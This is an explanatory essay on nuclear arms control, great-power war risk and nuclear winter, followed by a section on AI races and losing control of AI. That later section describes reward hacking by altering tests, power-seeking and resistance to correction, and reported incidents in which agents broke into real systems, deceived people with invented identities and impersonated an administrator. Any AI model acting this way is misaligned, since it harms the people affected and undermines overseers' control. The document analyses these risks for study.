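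A large advantage to striking first has a similar effect. If whoever attacks first wins 75 per cent of the time, attacking is worth 55 to either country, and no split can persuade both to hold back. The hope of future cooperation does not help if the loser of the first battle may not survive to retaliate. Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage has often caused a war on its own, since European states had lived at peace for years with the military technology of July 1914. It probably makes other disputes harder to settle by narrowing the range of deals both sides would accept.

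Some prizes, such as a throne, also seem impossible to divide. France and Prussia went to war in 1870 after a quarrel over who should be king of Spain. Fearon thinks that indivisible prizes explain little about why wars happen, because states can usually offer money or concessions on something else. Powell (2006) argues that such cases are really commitment problems. Two countries could avoid a war by tossing a coin for the throne, but the loser could still choose to fight.

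The theory assumes that leaders are rational and that they suffer the consequences of their decisions. Some leaders stand to gain from a war that other people will fight, and some want revenge or glory. Fearon sets these causes aside but does not think them unimportant.

### From the Cuban missile crisis to the first treaties

The world had about 300 nuclear warheads in 1950 and over 64,000 in 1986, according to Clare. The number grew partly because each side's weapons were targets for the other. A country that feared losing most of its missiles in a surprise attack wanted more of them, which gave its rival more targets to hit and so a reason to build more too.

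The two sides came closest to war in October 1962, after American spy planes photographed missile sites that the Soviet Union was secretly building in Cuba. President Kennedy ordered a naval blockade, but some of his advisers wanted an invasion. They did not know that Soviet troops on the island already had dozens of short-range nuclear weapons. Keeping this information private was especially dangerous because revealing it might have deterred an attack.

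On 27 October an American U-2 plane collecting data on Soviet nuclear tests lost its way near the North Pole and entered Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it, and American fighters armed with nuclear weapons took off to protect it. The pilot found the way out before the fighters met. The next day the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles from Cuba. Kennedy promised not to invade the island and secretly agreed to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. Both sides preferred this deal to war, but they nearly failed to reach it in time.

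The first agreements after the crisis dealt with the dangers it had exposed. Messages between the two leaders had taken hours to arrive, so in June 1963 their governments agreed to set up a "hotline", a direct teletype link between Washington and Moscow. It helped with accidents and misunderstandings, but leaders could still bluff over it.

In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, all of which they could detect from outside each other's territory. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on how to check for them. Fallout from an explosion in the air drifts across borders, where other countries can detect it, but an underground test could look like a small earthquake. The United States wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet soil, and the Soviet Union would accept no more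 than three.

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire any and to accept inspections of their nuclear plants. In return, they got help with nuclear energy and a promise that the nuclear powers would negotiate towards disarmament. Kennedy had feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, but only nine have it today. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The treaty is probably only part of the reason so few countries have the bomb, since many that could have built it were allies of the United States and relied on its protection.

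### Limits on missiles and warheads

The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) froze the number of American and Soviet long-range missile launchers in 1972. Each side could count the other's silos and submarines by satellite, so neither had to let in inspectors. But the agreement did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry, and both sides began to fit several.

Putting several warheads on each missile made a first strike more attractive. Suppose each side has 100 missiles in silos and needs two warheads to be sure of destroying one silo. If each missile carries one warhead, an attacker that fires all its missiles can be sure of destroying only 50 silos. If each carries ten, the attacker can destroy all 100 silos with 20 missiles and have 80 left. Submarines reduced the danger because they were much harder to find than silos, but the world's total number of warheads kept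 rising for another 14 years.

Counting warheads required on-site inspections, which the Soviet Union had always resisted until Mikhail Gorbachev accepted them. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 abolished a class of land-based missiles, and the two sides destroyed 2,692 of them while inspectors watched. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 limited each side to 6,000 long-range warheads, under its own counting rules. New START, which took effect in 2011, reduced the limit to 1,550 deployed warheads on no more than 700 missiles and bombers.

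By the start of 2026 the world total had fallen to 12,187 warheads, about 81 per cent below the 1986 figure. The treaties caused only part of the fall. In 1991 the American and Soviet presidents each announced that they would withdraw thousands of short-range weapons, without a treaty or inspections. The end of the Cold War had made both governments want smaller arsenals, and the treaties let each reduce its own without having to trust the other.

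### What the inspectors did

Under New START, twice a year each side gave the other a list of its missiles, bombers and launchers, with their locations. Each missile had its own identification number, and each side told the other when it moved or destroyed one. Both sides could check much of this by satellite, and had promised not to interfere with each other's satellites.

Each side could also make up to 18 inspections a year at short notice. At a missile base, the inspectors chose one missile and the hosts opened its nose. The hosts could cover the warheads to hide their design, so the inspectors could count them but learn little else. Such precautions matter because a state might refuse inspections that would help a rival plan an attack.

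A few inspections can be enough to deter serious cheating. Suppose a country secretly puts extra warheads on one missile in ten. Ten inspections of randomly chosen missiles would have a 65 per cent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of finding at least one violation, and 30 inspections would have a 96 per cent chance. A country that cheated on only one missile in a hundred would probably escape notice for years, but it would gain very little.

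New START placed no limit on warheads in storage or on short-range weapons, of which Russia has many more than the United States. But its inspections gave each side confidence that the other was not secretly preparing a large increase in the long-range weapons it had ready to fire. Without that confidence, each side has to plan for the worst that the other might be doing.

### The end of New START

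The inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START over American support for Ukraine, though it said it would keep to the limits. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. President Putin had offered to keep respecting the main limits for another year, but President Trump turned the offer down, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026).

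In *(Just Like) New START is Over*, a podcast recorded two days after the treaty expired, Lewis and Stein (2026) doubted that a reported handshake deal to stay within the limits for six months meant much without agreed definitions or inspections. The United States had cut the working missile tubes on each of its large submarines from 24 to 20, apparently in a way it could easily reverse. Lewis expected some submarines to go back to sea with more warheads, and Russia would have no way to count them.

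The number of warheads in the world is still falling as the United States and Russia dismantle old ones, but the number available for use has risen to 9,745. These figures come from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, as reported in Space War's *Nuclear weapons spending hits record high amid new 'arms race'*. The nine nuclear powers spent nearly $119 billion on their arsenals in 2025, 19 per cent more than in 2024.

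China has about 600 warheads and is producing more, according to *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026). The growth of its arsenal makes a new treaty harder to design. Some American strategists want enough weapons to match Russia and China together, while Russia wants to match the United States. Both can succeed only if China has none. China has little reason to accept a freeze that would leave it far behind, but a common limit of 1,550 warheads would let it more than double its arsenal.

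### The Shenzhen declaration

On 19 November 2026 Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen, China, and issued a joint "declaration toward peace". It reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. It set no timetable and did not mention negotiations on a three-way treaty, which China has always rejected because its arsenal is much smaller than those of the other two countries. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Trump also said that he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were a good idea.

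Daryl Kimball, the head of the Arms Control Association, called the declaration useful but "woefully insufficient". The three countries, with Britain and France, had said the same thing about nuclear war in 2022 and declared that their ultimate goal was a world without nuclear weapons. The five have held a formal dialogue on nuclear matters since 2010, with no tangible result on arms control. Kimball wants all five to freeze the size of their nuclear forces and stop adding warheads to existing missiles and bombers while the United States and Russia negotiate a successor to New START.

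Fearon's theory supports this criticism. A state that planned to expand its arsenal would sign a declaration as readily as one that did not, because signing requires no sacrifice. The other states would learn more from a freeze with inspections, which a state that planned to expand would be reluctant to accept. Eyal (2026) notes in *Why the world faces a new nuclear arms race* that all three countries are still upgrading and expanding their arsenals.

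A vague statement can still lead to an arms treaty. Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, points out that the line about nuclear war comes from a 1985 meeting between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev. The two leaders signed the INF Treaty two years later. But by then their governments were negotiating over specific weapons, which nobody is doing now.

### Has great-power war become less likely?

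Over the past 500 years there have been about two great-power wars a century. The last was the Korean War of 1950–53, in which Chinese and American troops fought each other, or the Second World War if China did not yet count as a great power. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that war is in long-term decline. Other supporters of this view point to nuclear deterrence, trade, international institutions and the spread of democracy. Democracy may explain peace within western Europe, but it cannot explain why the United States and the Soviet Union never went to war.

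The political scientist Bear Braumoeller disagreed in *Only the Dead* (2019). He counted how often states used force against each other, allowing for how many pairs of states were in a position to fight, and found no long-term decline. By this measure, the Cold War was more violent than any other period since 1816 apart from the world wars. In 2016, Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb examined 2,000 years of conflicts and also found no clear trend in the time between very large wars.

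Some decline in war may not show up in Braumoeller's data, which begin in 1816, just after the Napoleonic Wars. For that year they include only 23 states, 21 of them in Europe, which was then unusually peaceful. The data therefore cover a calm part of the world in the nineteenth century but nearly all of it in the twentieth.

The long peace since 1945 cannot settle the argument, because many different levels of risk would fit it:

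| Chance of a great-power war each year | Chance of 80 years without one | Chance of at least one in the next 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20% | 78% |
| 1% | 45% | 53% |
| 0.4% | 73% | 26% |
| 0.1% | 92% | 7% |

The top row is the historical average. At that rate, the chance of 80 years of peace would be about one in five. In 2018 the computer scientist Aaron Clauset calculated that the peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years before the data alone could show that the rate of war had changed. The record does count against much higher rates. At 5 per cent a year, the chance of 80 peaceful years would be under 2 per cent.

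Clare combined the two views. One hypothesis was that the risk is still 2 per cent a year, and the other that it fell by four-fifths after 1945, to 0.4 per cent. Before taking account of the long peace, Clare gave the constant risk a 65 per cent chance of being right. The 77 years of peace up to 2022 had a 21 per cent chance of happening under the constant risk and 73 per cent under the lower one. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the constant risk falls to

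(0.65 × 0.21) / (0.65 × 0.21 + 0.35 × 0.73) = 35%

Weighting the two forecasts accordingly gives a 45 per cent chance of a great-power war by 2100. This result depends partly on the starting weights. A starting weight of 80 per cent gives a 55 per cent chance of war, and a starting weight of 40 per cent gives about 35 per cent. The result depends at least as much on the assumption that the risk fell by four-fifths, which is a judgement rather than a measurement. Five forecasters from the group Samotsvety discussed the same question and put the chance at 23.5 per cent.

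80,000 Hours gives Clare's later estimate of about one in three by 2050. This is higher than the 22 per cent the calculation implies for the same period because Clare is concerned about current tensions. In 2023, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 20 per cent chance of a world war with more than 10 million deaths before 2050. All these figures are rough.

### How large such a war could be

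Most wars are small, but a few are enormous. In a list of 95 wars between states since 1816, the median war killed 8,000 people in battle and the average was 334,000. The Second World War, with nearly 17 million battle deaths, accounts for more than half of the total. War deaths have a fat tail, like the one Weitzman saw in climate damage, so the average of past wars is a poor guide to the next one.

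Braumoeller found no sign that small wars had become less likely to grow into large ones. According to the Mershon Center, a security research centre at Ohio State University, the model gives about a 13 per cent chance that, if states keep fighting 50 wars a century, one of the wars in the next 100 years will kill more than 1 per cent of the world's population in battle. With today's population, that would be over 80 million soldiers, nearly five times as many as died in the Second World War.

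Under the same model, each war has at least a 1 in 3,300 chance of killing everyone, which adds up to about 1.5 per cent over 50 wars. Clare thinks this is too high, because the model extrapolates to a war more than 100 times larger than any in the data. Governments would also have strong reasons to stop fighting long before a war reached that size. Clare puts the chance of an existential catastrophe caused directly by war in the next century at between 0.05 and 2 per cent. Tension between great powers also raises the risk from other threats, even without a war.

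Nuclear deterrence may have made great-power war both rarer and much worse. If it cut the number of such wars by four-fifths but made each one ten times as deadly, the expected number of deaths would double. Eighty years without a great-power war can't show whether deterrence has raised or lowered expected deaths, because they provide no evidence of how deadly a war between nuclear powers would be.

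### Nuclear winter

A nuclear war could kill far more people through hunger than through the explosions. Burning cities would produce soot, which rain would wash out of the lower atmosphere within weeks. But if the fires were intense enough to carry soot into the stratosphere, where there is no rain, it could block sunlight for years and ruin harvests around the world.

In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues combined models of climate, crops and fisheries to estimate the effects on food. Three of their six scenarios show the range:

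| Scenario | Soot in the stratosphere | Direct deaths | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, 100 small weapons | 5 million tonnes | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, 500 larger weapons | 47 million tonnes | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States, Russia and allies, 4,400 weapons | 150 million tonnes | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

In the largest war, the world's production of calories from crops and fishing would fall by about 90 per cent within three to four years. The last column assumes that international food trade stops and that people change how they use their crops only a little, so it is closer to a warning than a forecast. The largest scenario is also extreme because it assumes more weapons than New START allowed the United States and Russia to deploy between them, and assumes they hit places that would burn, whereas many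 warheads in a real war would probably be aimed at missile silos.

The biggest uncertainty is how much soot would reach the stratosphere. Researchers estimate this by multiplying the area on fire by the fuel per square kilometre, the share of fuel that burns, the soot produced per tonne burned and the share of soot that reaches the stratosphere. Errors in these five numbers compound. If each were 30 per cent lower than assumed, 150 million tonnes of soot would become 25 million. On Xia's figures, that would still leave more than a billion people without food.

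In 2018 a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory, led by Jon Reisner, simulated the fires from a war between India and Pakistan and found that very little soot would reach the stratosphere. Alan Robock, one of Xia's co-authors, and others replied that the simulation used a sparsely built suburb with too little to burn. In 2020 researchers at Lawrence Livermore, another American weapons laboratory, found that fires in densely built areas, which have more fuel, sent soot into the stratosphere, while fires in sparse areas mostly did not.

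Evidence from real fires is mixed. The atomic bomb started a firestorm in Hiroshima but not in Nagasaki. Other evidence comes from oil-well and forest fires, which are not much like burning cities. Smoke from Kuwait's burning oil wells in 1991 stayed too low to affect the world's climate, but smoke from large forest fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019–20 reached the stratosphere, where sunlight warmed it and made it rise further.

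Luisa Rodriguez, who studied each step from war to famine, estimated an 11 per cent chance that a nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia would cause a severe nuclear winter. Clare would lower this to perhaps 5 per cent because the research on soot is so disputed. The US National Academies reviewed the subject in 2025 without settling on a single estimate. They found large gaps in what scientists know about how modern cities would burn and how high the smoke would rise. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027.

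Even if the critics are right about the soot, a full nuclear war would be the worst disaster in history. The 360 million direct deaths in Xia's largest scenario are more than five times the death toll of the Second World War.

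## The race to build advanced AI and the risk of losing control of it

Unlike a nuclear weapon, an AI system can act without an order, so a developer that wins the race to build the most capable system could still lose control of it. That could happen suddenly, if an AI system seized power, or gradually, if people handed over more and more decisions until they could no longer take them back.

### How an AI system might seize power

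Developers train a modern AI system by adjusting it automatically, over and over, towards whatever behaviour scores well. They do not write its aims into it line by line. Suppose a company trains an AI agent to repair faulty software and gives it a point each time the program passes a set of tests. An agent that aims to repair the program will score well, but so will one that aims to make the tests pass by any means, and the company may see no difference between them until the second finds a way to alter the tests.

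An AI system is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developers did not intend. Many such aims sound harmless, but money, computers and freedom from interference help with almost any aim. An agent that aims to pass tests, for example, can pass more of them with these advantages, and it can pass none if somebody switches it off. A capable enough agent might therefore try to gain power and resist correction, even though nobody trained it to do either. It would also have a reason to behave well while people could still stop it, so good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of alignment than it looks.

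Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the danger of losing control of AI is greatest under the same conditions that would make a race worth winning. They reason that superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks, could give one country a decisive military advantage only if it improved too fast for rivals to keep up. Its developers would then have very little time to adapt their methods of control, and a system that could defeat other countries' armed forces could probably defeat its own country's too.

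The argument that people could lose control of advanced AI does not depend on how today's models behave. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger of the AI company Anthropic wrote that most current models seemed pretty well aligned, but that he was still very worried about later ones. The argument's weakest point is its assumption that a badly trained system will pursue its aims consistently enough to plan against people, when it might just make mistakes.

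### How people might hand over control

Suppose two insurers use AI to assess claims, and each employs people to check the AI's decisions. One insurer drops the checks, settles claims in minutes instead of days and cuts its prices. The other loses customers until it does the same. At first, either could bring the checks back within a month. After ten years, neither has anyone left who knows how to do the work, and an insurer that trained new staff to do it would lose customers to the other.

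The AI researcher Andrew Critch described a worldwide version of this in 2021. In his scenario, companies automate their management one after another and trade mostly with other automated companies. Together they grow much too fast for anyone to regulate, and eventually use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water. No single system is to blame, and shutting down one company would only leave more business for the others.

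In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) extend the argument from companies to governments and culture. Governments have had to take some account of their citizens' interests because they needed them as workers, soldiers and taxpayers. A government that could raise its revenue from a few AI companies and defend itself with machines would have less reason to do so. People could lose their influence this way without any single breakthrough in AI or any hostile AI system.

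Gradual loss of control could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted. No AI would seize power, but the two insurers would still drop their checks. Gradual loss of control is therefore a coordination failure in its own right, whereas competition contributes to a sudden takeover mainly by making a technical failure more likely.

In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2025) considers a gradual catastrophe in a world where many governments and companies continue to share power, change is slow enough for people to follow, and no AI agent has unlimited ambitions. Even under these conditions, he argues, AI could do several kinds of harm at once, each making the others worse. For example, disinformation might weaken trust in a government just as unemployment and cyberattacks on hospitals left people more dependent on it. Bales claims only that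 such a catastrophe is plausible enough to study. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a simpler path, in which AI displaces so many workers that people can no longer afford what they need to live.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios assume uninterrupted technical progress. The objection is fair because building advanced AI takes chip factories, power stations and willing investors. A society in serious trouble might stop supplying them, or vote to restrict AI while it still could. But competition also discourages restriction, since a country that did so alone could fall behind the others.

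### How far developers can trust their models

By late 2026 there was direct evidence of AI agents exceeding the limits people had set for them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The company had been testing the models' hacking skills and had told them they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet.

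A search of about 141,000 records found three of the cases. Anthropic came across the fourth, from January, only while collecting records to share with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

The UK's AI Security Institute asked Anthropic's Mythos 5 model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and deliberately left the internet connected. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. The institute reported that agents invented human identities and used them to deceive people. The test was not typical of ordinary use, because Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were switched off.

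OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has had similar trouble. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, recounts how the company's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to help each other with their tasks. Some of them posed as an administrator by registering a nearly identical username with one Cyrillic letter in it. In September a US Senate subcommittee heard evidence on another case, involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026) discusses that case alongside similar risks across the industry.

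Moody objects to the word "rogue" because it treats software as a person and obscures what went wrong. The agents seem to have been pursuing the tasks people had set them, and nobody has reported an attempt to seize power. But as in the software example above, the agents did what would get the task done, including things their developers would have forbidden.

In August 2026 Anthropic raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that serious undetected misalignment is very unlikely, and that monitoring would probably stop most of the harm from lesser kinds. It also lists ways this could be wrong. For instance, the models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, or their abilities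 may change suddenly as they get bigger.

METR reviewed this part of the report in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but they based this more on the models' limited capabilities than on Anthropic's training and safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also suggested to them that its monitoring was weaker than it appeared. The review was fairly brief and relied on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but did not remove anything.

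A model that is safe because it is not very capable becomes less safe as it improves. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that the abilities needed for AI research are growing fast and getting harder to measure. These abilities matter most, because AI that speeds up AI research leaves people less time to find and fix problems. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's July models may already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic is developing AI about twice as fast as it was a year ago, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026).

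Competition also makes it harder for outsiders to check how dangerous the race is. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative because, Anthropic said, the evidence could help other developers go faster.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control. Companies report results on alignment tests, but training may simply have taught the models to do well on those tests. The best current evidence suggests that the models of mid-2026 were unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but it gives much less assurance about their successors.

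### A model of the race

If careful work takes time, a developer can get ahead by doing less of it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

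A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that there are n teams and that none of them knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team reduces its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has only added to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

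se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

If this is greater than 1, the teams choose complete safety. Otherwise, more teams or more enmity makes each team less careful. A larger μ makes them more careful, because differences in capability then decide the race and neglecting safety gains little.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know their own capability, or everyone's. With μ at 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

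| | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Surprisingly, the race is more dangerous when everyone's capability is public, because the leading team then keeps only as much safety as its lead allows. With enmity at 1, a leader with a lead of 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70 per cent chance of disaster. Without this information, a team would not know that it had a close rival.

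There are exceptions. Extra teams can reduce the risk if capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. With μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, increasing the number of teams from two to five lowers the risk from 3 per cent to 1.3 per cent. This is because only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. When capability matters little and enmity is low, making every team's capability public can also be safer than letting each team know only its own.

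The finding about information is compatible with the stag hunt, in which information helps hunters to cooperate, because the two involve different kinds of information. A team that knows how strong a rival is can work out how many safety precautions it must skip to stay ahead. If it also knows that the rival is keeping its side of an agreement, it no longer has a reason to skip any. Public rankings of AI models reveal a lot about rivals' strength, while inspections would show whether they are keeping an agreement.

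The model is too simple for its percentages to mean much. It has one race with one winner, and it assumes that safety always slows a team down. A commenter on the forum LessWrong suggested that teams may need some safety just to make their AI work in the real world. For example, a company cannot sell an agent that deletes its customers' files. Developers therefore have a reason to prevent failures that customers would notice, but much less reason to prevent a failure that would appear only once AI was far more powerful.

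### Two developers and a prize of 100

A smaller example shows how the same race can be a different game depending on what the developers stand to lose. Two developers, A and B, compete for a prize worth 100. If both speed up or neither does, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning. If only one speeds up, its chance rises to 80 per cent. Each developer that speeds up also adds 5 percentage points to the chance of a disaster that would hurt both.

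If a disaster costs each developer 200, speeding up alone is worth 80 − 0.05 × 200 = 70. If both speed up, the chance of disaster is 10 per cent and each gets 50 − 0.10 × 200 = 30. This table gives A's payoff for that case and for two others, and B's payoffs are the same with the roles reversed:

| A | B | Disaster costs each 200 | Disaster costs each 700 | As before, but holding back alone costs a further 20 |
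|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Speeds up | Holds back | 70 | 45 | 45 |
| Holds back | Speeds up | 10 | −15 | −35 |
| Speeds up | Speeds up | 30 | −20 | −20 |

If a disaster would mean a loss of 200, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by speeding up, whatever the other does, so both speed up and get 30 instead of the 50 they would get if both held back. If the loss would be 700, each side does better by holding back, again whatever the other does, so both hold back without an agreement.

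In the last column, a developer that holds back alone loses another 20, perhaps because it can no longer influence how its rival uses the technology. This makes the race an assurance game. A prefers to hold back if B does (50 against 45), and to speed up if B does (−20 against −35). A should therefore hold back only if it thinks B is more than 75 per cent likely to hold back too.

Speeding up always raises a developer's expected prize money by 30, but it also adds an expected loss equal to 5 per cent of what a disaster would cost that developer. Without the extra loss of 20, a developer should therefore speed up if a disaster would cost it less than 600. With the extra loss, the race is an assurance game if a disaster would cost each developer between 600 and 1,000. If it would cost each more than 1,000, both hold back whatever they expect the other to do.

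When developers disagree even slightly about the risk, the more optimistic one can cause both to speed up. Suppose each developer would lose 700 in a disaster, but B thinks that speeding up adds only 4 percentage points to the chance of one. B expects to gain 30 and lose 28, so it speeds up whatever A does. If A would lose the further 20 by holding back alone, it will speed up too, even though it still thinks that doing so adds 5 points.

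These sums leave out the harm to everyone else. If the rest of the world would lose 100,000 in a disaster, each developer that speeds up imposes an expected loss of 5,000 on people who have no say in the race, to gain 30 that would otherwise have gone to its rival. The developers would make the same choices if the harm to others were ten times as large. The sums also leave out benefits to others, such as getting new medicines sooner, but those would have to be very large to outweigh this loss.

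### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game

People who expect a race between countries often believe that the winner could dominate everyone else. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage. That year a commission advising the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AI as capable as people. A country that expected such an advantage might race even if it were sure its rivals had stopped, which would put it in a prisoner's dilemma.

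Katzke and Futerman accept the premise of a decisive advantage but draw the opposite conclusion. A nuclear-armed rival that expected to be at another country's mercy might attack that country's data centres before it finished building superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. If the project survived, the country running it could lose control of the system. If it kept control, the few people in charge of the system would have enormous power over their own country. A government that understood these risks would prefer that nobody built superintelligence, and would race only if it expected others to.

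Katzke and Futerman use an assurance game to illustrate the choice between racing to build advanced AI and holding back. Each country gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If q is the chance that the rival holds back, the expected payoff is 10q for holding back and 2q + (1 − q) for racing. Holding back is therefore better whenever q is above 1/9, or about 11 per cent, so even rough inspections would give each country enough assurance to hold back.

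In another, much less encouraging example from the same paper, the United States thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one. If it doesn't, it thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, which it regards as just as bad as losing control of its own. So it builds one. Given the 10 per cent risk, it would hold back only if it were more than 90 per cent sure that China would too.

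In the example that requires 11 per cent confidence, being the only country to hold back is just slightly worse than an all-out race, while in the American example it is as bad as human extinction. Governments that take the second view could be in an assurance game and still need very good inspections.

Katzke and Futerman think good inspections are possible because developing superintelligence would take enormous data centres that satellites could see. They concede that a treaty on AI in general would probably fail, since military and civilian systems look almost the same and inspectors could learn too much. They expect a superintelligence project to be easier to tell apart, but that is harder to believe in 2026, when the companies working on the most advanced models also sell AI to the public. They also note that control would become harder if developers could spread training across many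 sites or do it with far fewer chips.

Self-interest alone might lead governments to hold back if they thought the danger was great enough. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that it could lead countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence. In the two-developer example, self-interest leads both sides to hold back when each would lose 700 in a disaster and there is no extra penalty for holding back alone.

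Companies have weaker reasons to hold back than countries do. A country could lose millions of people in a disaster, but a company's shareholders can lose no more than their investment. The people who run AI companies have their own lives and families to think about, and some take the danger seriously. Even so, much of the harm from a disaster would fall on people outside the company, as in the prisoner's dilemma in the table.

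*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints a reply in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes a "race to the top", where a company shows that it can build AI responsibly and so raises standards across the industry. Amodei argues that this works far better if the company is at the frontier. A company that fell behind would then lose influence as well as customers, which resembles the extra loss of 20.

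Amodei was answering the critic Nathan Calvin, who had listed things Anthropic had done that looked more like ordinary racing, including signing $500 billion in deals for computing power and dropping a promise to slow down or stop unilaterally if it couldn't show that its models were safe enough. Amodei called the deals normal business, said the company needed the flexibility that came with changing the promise, and listed sacrifices it had made for safety. Outsiders can't easily settle this argument, because a company would stay at the frontier and say it was doing so for safety whether it was in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. A better test is whether a company slows down when it can see that its rivals are slowing down.

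### The case that the danger is overstated

Some experts think the disaster is too unlikely for either game to describe AI well. In the 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet. They expected it to change the world, but over decades, because organisations take a long time to adapt their work to a new technology and are slowest where mistakes are dangerous. An AI system would have to prove itself on minor tasks before anyone trusted it with important ones.

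Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power. A very capable system can do little harm if people limit its access to what it needs, monitor it and can shut it down. These methods do not depend on the system having good aims, and companies already use them to protect themselves from hackers and dishonest employees.

They doubt that competition always leads to carelessness, and point to self-driving cars. Uber and Cruise gave up their robotaxi programmes after serious accidents, while the more cautious Waymo expanded. In the two-developer example, suppose customers distrusted hasty developers so much that speeding up raised a developer's chance of winning by only 5 points. A developer that sped up would then gain 5 and lose 10, even with a disaster loss of 200, so both would hold back.

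This argument is good for products whose failures are visible and costly to their makers. It is weaker for a failure that appears only when AI systems are very powerful, because customers cannot punish a company for a disaster that has not happened yet. Slow adoption also does not rule out a gradual loss of control. The insurers in the earlier example could drop their checks over twenty years and see good results at every step.

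Slow adoption also does not apply inside AI companies, which can use a new model as soon as they have built it. According to Calvin's list, Claude now leads 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI development tasks. If AI speeds up AI research, capabilities could grow very quickly even while hospitals and banks are slow to adopt earlier models.

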